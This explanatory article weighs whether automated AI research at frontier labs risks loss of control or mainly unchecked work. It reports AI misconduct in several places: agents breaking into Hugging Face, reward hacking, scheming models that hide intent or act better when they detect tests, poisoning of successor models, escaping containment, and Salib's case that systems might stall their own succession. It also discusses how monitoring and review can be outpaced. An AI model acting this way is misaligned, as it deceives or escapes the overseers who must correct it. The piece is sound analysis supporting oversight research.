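# Automated AI research: a risk of losing control, or a failure to check the work?

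## What automated AI research is and what the dispute is about

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), now do a good deal of their research this way. The dispute is about what makes it dangerous. Some people fear that AI systems will come to pursue aims nobody gave them, and that people will lose the means to correct them. Others fear that companies in a hurry to beat each other will build on work no one has checked.

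Most of this work uses agents, which are AI models set up to take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as code and the web. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question, an agent can open the files, run the program, read the error message and try again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally have taken two or three days.

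### How a model gets made

Work on a new model starts with ideas for improving it, such as a different mix of training data or a change in the training procedure. Engineers turn the ideas into code, and researchers try them out in small experiments. The ideas that hold up go into a large training run, in which computers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Tests then measure what the model can do and how safely it behaves, and somebody decides whether to release it. The real process is messier and constantly returns to earlier steps. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on trends in AI, has tried to write down all of this work. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are the group's own judgement, and it calls the list a first attempt.

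People have kept the largest role in the first stage of research, choosing what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own practice up to August, sorts its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories and reports that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal.

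That line may be moving, though it is hard to say how fast. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments when a colleague had taken a research session down a wrong path, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. But these moments were picked because the person had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments where the person's step was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore decent evidence that newer models choose better than older ones, but weak evidence about whether they choose better than researchers.

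Code is at the other extreme. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. Agents also build other materials, such as reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that a Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, where an employee of one leading company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of these environments, far more than he could have made by himself.

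AI systems have taken over much of the work of running experiments, as they have with coding, when someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up. At OpenAI, agents now do much more of the monitoring of runs and technical troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the office hours where researchers used to bring their broken experiments. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, cites an OpenAI employee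 who described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct.

Research described as "largely automated" can still involve a lot of human steering. OpenAI looked at tasks that agents had completed successfully over the previous six months and that would take a person four to eight hours. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of them.

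People and AI systems share the work of evaluation, which makes the process a little circular. Toner and colleagues describe developers using language models to grade the output of language models at massive scale, for filtering training data, safety training and marking solutions to problems. The companies' figures on their agents' performance come partly from the same method. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge whether a Claude coding session succeeded. OpenAI uses an agent to classify the results of its agents' tasks, though it leaves out tasks whose outcome it cannot establish.

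People still make the final decisions about whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This summer, for example, OpenAI's managers suspended reinforcement learning on their newest models for two weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How far it has gone

The most quoted number comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work by August. "Led" means that Claude can take a broad instruction and do most of the task from start to finish while people supervise, as Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains. A person still approves the results, so the 26% is not the share of research that no longer needs people. According to Scribner, Anthropic also reported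 that AI collaborates on 90% of the work. Both percentages depend on how one divides research into pieces and weighs them. Depending on the method, a hundred small bug fixes could count as much more or much less work than one decision about what to train next.

OpenAI instead measures working time. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total was below the human one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August. That figure covers the whole company, including sales and contracts, so the two ratios are not comparable. An agent's hour is also not worth as much as a person's, because a researcher can start four agents at once and throw away what three of them produce. Use varies widely between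 researchers too. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because computing power is limited and because the tasks that resist automation come to take up more of everyone's time.

OpenAI says it has reached one milestone it set for itself, an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

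Nearly all of this is what companies have chosen to publish about themselves. Toner and colleagues complained in January that the public evidence was patchy and voluntary. It has since improved, but most of it is still voluntary. The main outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and reviews companies' claims about risk. METR's researchers saw internal evidence on the speed of progress at Anthropic, and Anthropic then redacted most of what they had found most informative.

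### Where it might lead

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system designs and trains a better AI system, which then does the same, with little or no human work in between. An engineer having Claude repair a training script would not qualify. Fortune notes that some companies use the term more broadly, for any contribution AI makes to improving models, and by that standard it began years ago. Some of the disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has "started" probably comes from these different definitions.

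The idea is much older than the technology. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley made the argument more formal in the 2000s and 2010s, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts, but it remained speculative.

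By 2026 AI companies were planning for automated AI research. In May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June he and Favaro wrote that Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement (RSI) and that it was not inevitable, but that it could arrive sooner than most institutions were ready for. In September OpenAI said that it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra thought this statement was already out of date (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based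 on what it expected from future models.

### What could go wrong

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Suppose a company wants a coding agent that produces working software, but training leaves it with a tendency to produce whatever reviewers will approve. No one can tell the difference as long as the reviewers check the code carefully. Once they get tired, or the code gets too long to read, the agent may produce code that they approve but that doesn't work.

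Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In a test like Anthropic's speed test, an agent might store the answers needed to pass the correctness checks instead of computing them, which would make the program extremely fast but useless. This could indicate that the system has the wrong aims or merely that the test was badly built, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

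For most of this debate, loss of control can be defined as a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or reverse what an AI system does or causes. One example would be an agent that copied itself to computers its developer could not reach and kept running there.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and found that even people who write about losing control at length tend not to establish what control is. Most of the definitions they collected concern control of the AI, which is lost when oversight fails to constrain it or it operates outside human command. Their own definition starts with what people want. People are in control if they can choose goals that they could plausibly reach and that are "not a foregone conclusion", and then reach them reliably. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing what is going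 on, deciding what to do about it and intervening.

Under this definition, an AI company's managers have lost some control if they set a safety standard for a model and can no longer tell whether the model meets it, because the sensing part of the loop has failed. This is true even if the model has done nothing odd. Chin and colleagues accept this kind of consequence. They argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause the loss. Their definition is careful and useful, but it covers both of the fears that divide people here. The narrower sense, about correcting, stopping and reversing, keeps the two fears separate.

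Verification means checking that a result or system is what its producer claims, without simply taking the producer's word for it. Examples include running a mathematical proof through a proof-checking program and having a second team repeat an experiment from the raw data. Asking the agent whether it is sure does not count, because that still relies on the agent's word. Using a second copy of the same model as a grader falls somewhere in between, since both copies may well miss the same errors.

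### The two views

On the loss-of-control view, automated AI research is dangerous because AI systems may pursue aims nobody intended and escape correction. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that making the process fully autonomous was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Some of the people automating the research share a more conditional form of this concern. Favaro and Clark write that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compares modern AI to an alien form of life. "We cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default," he wrote in an essay described in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). He wants people to remain part of the process as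 research is automated.

On the verification view, the danger is that organisations will rely on automated work they have not checked, rather than that machines will act for themselves. The view has no obvious spokesman and has to be pieced together from people who hold parts of it. One part is doubt about how much automation has achieved. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, and that experiments in having models improve other models have brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Scribner cites critics who see the current milestones as progress in automated coding, not a sign of approaching doom. The other part is concern about oversight. Toner and colleagues expect heavily automated research to leave fewer results that people can read and less time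 to review them, while competition pushes companies to automate as fast as they can. They do not belong wholly to this side, because several participants in their workshop also feared that misaligned systems might turn the research process to their own ends, a possibility that Toner and colleagues include but class as more speculative.

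## The argument for each view

People who expect a loss of control rely on a series of claims that must all be true. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, begins with three conditions in *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026): a company uses an AI system for its AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is misaligned and prone to scheme, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share. Apollo then looks at ways such a system could pass its misalignment on to the models it helps to build. The final claim is that people notice too late to undo the result.

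### How people could lose control

Few people dispute that companies are handing research over to AI systems. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the companies also intend to supervise that research less closely. If things go as OpenAI and Anthropic hope, Piper writes, hundreds of thousands of agents will run the experiments while a human manager reads reports written by AI systems, and each new report will arrive before the manager has finished the previous one. There aren't enough people to monitor that many agents, so the companies would depend on AI systems to find out what was happening in their own data centres. Piper cites an OpenAI figure that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months.

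Piper's title is a bit strong, since a company can plan to supervise each experiment less without planning to give up the power to stop them. Still, this part of the argument doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake, because the companies have announced less supervision as a goal.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that the systems will be capable enough. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They report tentative extrapolations in which AI systems carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They estimate that once a system matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the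 thousands that the leading companies now employ.

Adding researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress, because discoveries tend to get harder once the easy ones are made. Chan, Winter and colleagues measure whether added effort outweighs this rising difficulty with a number called the returns to research effort, r. If r is below 1, discoveries get harder faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress slows. At exactly 1 progress continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

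Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but Chan, Winter and colleagues don't know whether experiments have to grow that way. Training runs also take time, currently three months or more in some cases, and some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long while.

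Faster AI research leaves people less time to notice that a system has a bad aim, though speed does not itself cause bad aims. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that AI capabilities might speed up relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives a reason to expect this. An agent trying to make a model better at coding has a score to work towards. On one standard test of software repair, the best models went from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Honesty and a system's willingness to let people correct it are much harder to score. Anthropic's agents have done well on one safety problem, but people chose that problem and built the scoring for it.

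The claim about scheming is the hardest to test. Apollo Research acknowledges that a scheming system would by definition hide its intentions, and concludes that a developer could plausibly deploy one unknowingly. Lermen collects evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal workings found signs of such awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed the corresponding internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly. Good test results therefore probably make a model look somewhat better behaved than it is. This doesn't show that the model has a secret goal, and the claim becomes untestable if a lack of evidence is treated as a sign of concealment.

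By Lermen's estimate, people trying to catch such a system by watching its work would have far more to read than they could manage. Ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would get through roughly 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, or about a ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity, that share falls to about a millionth by 2030.

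The comparison is less alarming than it looks, because most of what an agent writes on the way to a result isn't worth reading, just as most lines of a web server's log aren't. But then an automated system has to choose what people see, and Lermen notes that building a reliable one is itself one of the goals of alignment research. Companies can also scan an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This works only as long as the reasoning stays readable, and an agent told to make the next model more efficient might, without any bad intention, adopt a method that leaves no readable text. Lermen also expects people to stop double-checking once the first few rounds of output have turned out fine, as operators of other automated systems tend to.

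A system that got past all this would have many chances to influence its successors. Agents already help filter training data and grade practice answers. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later models in this way, or escape the computers meant to contain them. Today a company that discovers a bad model can retrain it, go back to an earlier one or pause. Lermen calls it an "unrecoverable alignment failure" when a system is capable enough to block all three.

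### Whether a flaw grows or shrinks

People could also lose control without any AI plotting to take it, if rare misalignment compounds in the way Favaro and Clark of Anthropic warn about. In their account, the failures could keep "growing more frequent but less understood" from one model to the next.

Favaro and Clark give no numbers, but invented ones show how this would work. Suppose a model goes wrong in 0.1% of its actions, and each new generation goes wrong 1.5 times as often as the last. The rate after n generations is 0.1% × 1.5ⁿ, which is about 0.8% after five generations and 5.8% after ten. If each generation instead goes wrong 0.8 times as often as the last, the rate after ten is about 0.01%. The multiplier matters far more than the initial rate, because halving the initial rate would delay the growth by less than two generations.

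Better checking could lower the multiplier. If the company finds and removes a share c of the flaw before the next model can learn from it, the multiplier becomes 1.5 × (1 − c). This falls below 1 once the checks remove more than a third of the flaw, and to 0.8 if they remove a little under half. This is encouraging because the checks can be far from perfect.

But checks remove only the errors they can find. Suppose the company's checks never catch a tenth of the original flaw. That part still grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation, even as the company sees its known problems shrink. After ten generations, it reaches about 0.6% and makes up nearly all of the remaining flaw.

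These figures are not a forecast. They assume a constant multiplier because that is simplest, but the multiplier could differ from flaw to flaw, and engineers would surely notice and fix many faults long before one action in 17 went wrong. Favaro and Clark allow that aligned models might find better safety methods than people have, or be wise enough to halt development if they can't. They add that people may not build the tools needed to tell which of these trends they are on. Without those tools, a company with a multiplier of 0.8 wouldn't know that it was safe.

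### Work that nobody has checked

According to the verification view, automated research can go wrong even if the machine has no aims. When a company rushing to keep up with its rivals builds on results it hasn't checked, some of those results will be wrong, and the errors will carry over into later work.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Salvaggio borrows from a recent technical paper the idea that anyone who builds an improvement loop is claiming that some signal can replace human judgement. When a company trains a coding model, the signal might be whether the program passes its tests. When it filters data, the signal might be a grade from another model. People chose these signals, and some will have been bad choices. The "self" that improves therefore includes the models, tests and graders, along with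 the staff who put them together. If it produces something harmful, an investigator would do better to ask which signal replaced whose judgement than what the machine wanted.

Salvaggio also doubts that the loop can run away. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing code that passes a test, and those gains may not carry over to choosing a good hypothesis or abandoning a bad one. Salvaggio cites a study in which research agents handled the engineering but failed at both. On this account, a closed loop with no fresh input ends up amplifying its own output.

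This is a good objection to the assumption that every ability rises together, but it may be weaker in AI research than elsewhere. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the field is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so agents can try a change and quickly see whether it helps. In any case, a loop that doesn't work is safe only if people realise that it doesn't. A company that mistook noise for progress would have the problem the verification view describes.

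Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe that problem more exactly in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing results for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, which covers expertise, staff time and monitoring tools, because a company might have the capacity but not use it, either to save money or because its staff are careless.

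Automation can widen the gap between how much checking the work needs and how much people can do. Agents produce more experiments, code and decisions to review. If progress is fast, each decision may also matter more, because the next model could be a much bigger jump in capability. The company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work by hand.

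But automation can also narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to review it. Agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that few employees would put up with. The agents may eventually make fewer mistakes than people do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues compare this to higher-level programming languages, which let people write far more complex software that still does roughly what they meant. They don't claim to know which effects will be larger, and they add that researchers may spend the time they save on making models more capable.

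The gap can widen even while agents improve. At a hypothetical company, 20 reviewers can each carefully read 10 code changes a week, just enough to cover the 200 its agents produce. Output then doubles every six months while the number of reviewers stays the same. As the agents improve, the share of faulty changes falls from 2% to 1% after a year and to 0.5% after two.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
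|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a week | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Share the staff can read with care | 100% | 25% | 6% |
| Faulty changes a week that nobody has read | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Time for each change if the staff look at all of them | 4 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |

No system in this example has aims of its own. The agents make a quarter as many errors per change as they did at the start, but the company still lets more errors through every week. Real companies may already face some of this problem, since Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck.

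The obvious remedy is to have AI systems review the changes too. Suppose they clear nine in ten of the 3,200 changes, leaving 320 for people. A staff of 20 still could not read that many carefully, and the company would be relying on the AI systems' judgement for the other 2,880. The staff could check a random sample of those to estimate how often the AI systems are wrong. This would be sensible and take little effort, but somebody has to decide to do it.

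### Measuring the gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures that would show whether companies are keeping up. Half of them track how far automation has gone and how fast AI is improving:

- scores on tests of AI research tasks;
- comparisons of AI systems working alone, people working alone and mixed teams;
- reductions in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance;
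- surveys of staff about how they use AI and how much it helps;
- the number of researchers and how their performance varies;
- the division of computing power between research activities;
- the share of research spending that goes on computing.

The other half concern oversight more directly. Companies would record how researchers spend their time, how much AI influences high-stakes decisions such as launching a training run, and which actions agents may take without approval. They would also test models for misaligned behaviour.

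The remaining three measures are the most useful for this dispute. To look for defects, a company would take random samples of AI-generated code, analyses and training logs. It would record what review each item had received, any defects found and how long they went unnoticed. More defects would suggest a wider oversight gap. If the amount of review had stayed the same, more defects would also suggest that the work now needs more review.

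A company could also test its safeguards by telling a model to sabotage an experiment or plant a hidden weakness in code, then counting how often anyone catches it. This shows how well the safeguards work, but not whether a model would try sabotage without being told to. For that, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest a log of real incidents in which systems subverted the research process, with an assessment of whether each one looked goal-directed or more like a misunderstood instruction.

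Together, these records could separate the two views fairly well. If a company found more and more defects but no subversion, its problem would be unchecked work. If its log filled up with goal-directed sabotage, people who worry about misaligned systems would have a much stronger case. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues admit that a system that evades detection won't appear in the log.

### Whether an AI system would want a successor

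Older arguments about intelligence explosions often assume that a capable system would improve itself if it could, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that such a system would not want to, because a more capable successor would threaten the system that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. Salib, a law professor, uses "fearing" and "wanting" only as shorthand for how AI systems would act.

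Training doesn't reliably give a system the goal its trainers had in mind. If a company rewards a system for making paper clips, for example, the system might come to value bending metal, which is how it earned the reward. That system might then consider building a better paper-clip maker using the same reward. The new system might discover that casting clips is more efficient than bending them and come to value casting instead. The company would see this as an improvement, but the first system would face a powerful rival for the supply of metal. Exact copies of the first system could also become rivals if each one valued only the metal it had bent itself.

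Salib thinks that what happens next depends on the order in which a system gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. In three of the six possible orders, the system learns to align successors before it recognises the danger, and it improves itself without ever pausing. In the other three, it pauses at some point. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognising the risk, then self-improvement, then alignment, because each seems harder than the last. In that case, a system of roughly human ability would prefer to pause until it had solved alignment. Salib also argues that AI systems could cooperate to resist improvement more easily than people can.

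The obvious reply is that a company can run the loop whether or not its systems want it to. Staff decide to train a new model, pay for the computers and assign the tasks. An agent can clean up data for the next model without having an opinion about being succeeded. Salib concedes that people might build dangerous systems without any help from AI. If a company were determined to continue, Salib's pause would happen only if its systems resisted their instructions, perhaps by stalling the research, and that would do little to reassure people worried about losing control.

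Part of Salib's argument still holds despite this reply, and it counts against the more deliberate version of the threat. Apollo Research is concerned with misaligned systems that pass on their misalignment. If aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI system as it is for people, a scheming system might well produce a successor with quite different aims. Those aims could still be bad for people, but the two systems wouldn't necessarily work together. Salib's argument doesn't rule out the accidental compounding that Favaro and Clark describe, since nobody has to intend it.

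### Is unchecked work the only danger?

The strictest form of the verification view, that unchecked work is the *only* danger, is hard to defend. Apollo Research's scenario depends on a developer unknowingly deploying a scheming system, which is a failure of checking. If the developer could reliably tell what the system was pursuing, it could keep the system away from its research. So unchecked work may be how people lose control, and both views can be true.

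People can also lose control when an AI system has no aims of its own. Suppose an agent writes a program to filter training data, the program has an ordinary bug, and nobody reviews it. Several generations of models learn from the filtered data, and each helps to prepare the data for the next. By the time someone finds the bug, the staff who understood the system have left, and every tool the company could use for repairs has traces of the same fault. The company can switch its models off, but it has lost the practical ability to correct them. Apollo Research's map leaves out cases like this because people do some of the damage, and the map covers only pathways in which an AI system carries out the harmful steps itself.

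The two views differ mainly on what kind of checking would be enough. Someone who expects ordinary errors can rely on more reviewers, random samples and repeated experiments. Those methods may fail against a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, or that can make bad work look good to a reviewer. Protecting against such a system might require a check it can't influence, and some work might have to wait until one exists.

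### Four questions to ask of a case

Four questions help to separate the views when something goes wrong.

A case directly supports the loss-of-control view if the system kept working towards an outcome outside its task, especially if it found a way around obstacles or hid what it was doing. If the system only gave a wrong answer or misread an instruction, the case supports the view indirectly at most, by showing that people weren't paying attention. Reward hacking is hard to classify because the company did ask for a high score, but not for the method the system used to get it.

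*Would competent checking have caught the problem?* "Competent" should mean checking that a careful organisation would have done at the time, at a reasonable cost, because almost anything looks catchable in hindsight. If such checking would have caught the problem, the organisation failed to do something it could have done, even if the system also behaved badly.

A reviewer might catch a clumsy deception today but miss a better one from next year's more capable model. However, a more capable model may also make fewer honest mistakes and come with better monitoring tools. A proof-checking program is a strong check because it applies the same rules however capable the prover is. A reviewer who judges a report by whether it sounds convincing offers much weaker protection.

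Whether people lost control depends on whether they could still have stopped the system. Stopping it requires noticing the problem in time and having a working way to pause the system, retrain it or restore an older version. Switching off one agent may not be enough if others have already used its output. If people ended an incident with a single command, they hadn't lost control, though the incident can still be a serious warning.

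A single incident can support both views. A system might pursue a goal nobody wanted, in a way any competent reviewer would have spotted, and staff might shut it down within the hour. This would show that systems can have unintended aims, but also that ordinary checking would have dealt with this one. How worrying the incident is would depend mostly on how well the same check would work on a more capable system.

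### Whether new evidence could settle the matter

The Georgetown workshop in July 2025 gives some reason to doubt that evidence will settle the disagreement, although its participants were arguing mainly about pace and not directly about the two views. Participants with strong opinions fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off. Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to tell in advance from evidence which group was right, because each could explain why contrary results were temporary.

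For example, models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software around the model and predict that the problem would soon go away. Similarly, the growing share of tasks being automated looked like acceleration to people who expected fast progress, but to people who expected slow progress it could mean that companies were automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and assess, and would soon run out of them.

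People could argue about control in the same way. If an AI system misbehaves, one person may see an early warning and another a badly configured computer. If a year passes without incident, one may conclude that the safeguards work and the other that the systems have learned to hide their misbehaviour. Toner and colleagues still wanted companies to share more data, and most of their suggestions are quite practical. They suggested tracking how often people review agents' tasks or step in, and whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. They also suggested comparing how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI and to those designed mainly by people, as a sign of how far managers trust the agents' judgement.

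Evidence of this sort can help show what a system did, whether anyone checked its work and whether people could have stopped it, but it is much less useful for predicting how a more capable system would behave under the same checks. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should start preparing for one before knowing which group was right.

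## How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

Participants in the Georgetown workshop argued about pace with little data from inside the companies. METR has since seen a good deal of that data at Anthropic. In its assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Readers can examine part of the evidence for the doubling but very little of the evidence that AI caused it, because Anthropic removed most of the latter.

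### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary of the assessment, puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes measurements from the separate stages of training and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

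This was far more than any outsider had seen before, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

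METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR disclosed a subtler pressure, which is that it may not get the same access next time if it criticises a company's redactions.

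### How to measure the pace

Model capability has no natural unit, so METR used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Combining them is harder than taking an average, because a test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, and a model from 2024 may have few tests in common with one from 2026.

The index deals with this through item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model gets an ability and every test gets a difficulty, and a computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. In simplified form:

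expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

The method estimates each model's ability, each test's difficulty, and how sharply each test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A model can be rated without taking every test, as long as enough of its tests overlap with those taken by other models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method, Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so outsiders can't directly compare Anthropic's ratings with Epoch AI's public ones.

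To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the ratings against time and fits a line in two pieces, one for the earlier period and one for the later. The acceleration factor is the later slope divided by the earlier one. If the best models' ratings had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19, the factor would be 1.9.

METR estimates that Anthropic has made progress about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

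The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the released models could still argue that the trend was unchanged apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview this spring. The recent internal models, which outsiders can't test, make that argument hard to maintain and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, in which case those companies' scores may distort the comparison.

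A factor can also be high because the earlier period was slow, which METR lists among the ways it could be wrong. Epoch AI found that on three measures of capability, the scores of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had risen roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about halfway through METR's baseline period. Some of the 1.9 may therefore come from comparing a period when reasoning models were new with one when everybody had them. That would be a real speed-up, but it could have happened without AI doing any of the research.

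Even a perfect measurement would cover only the kind of work in the tests, which is mostly tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's best models are also getting close to answering every question correctly, so further gains are becoming harder to measure.

### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

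METR listed in a table the material it had seen but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason is believable, since a competitor could learn a lot from knowing which methods produced the gains. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and only people who have read the missing passages can judge how much had to be withheld.

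Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Readers can assess the slopes on the graph themselves, but they have little more than METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration. Full publication might not have settled the question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to read it.

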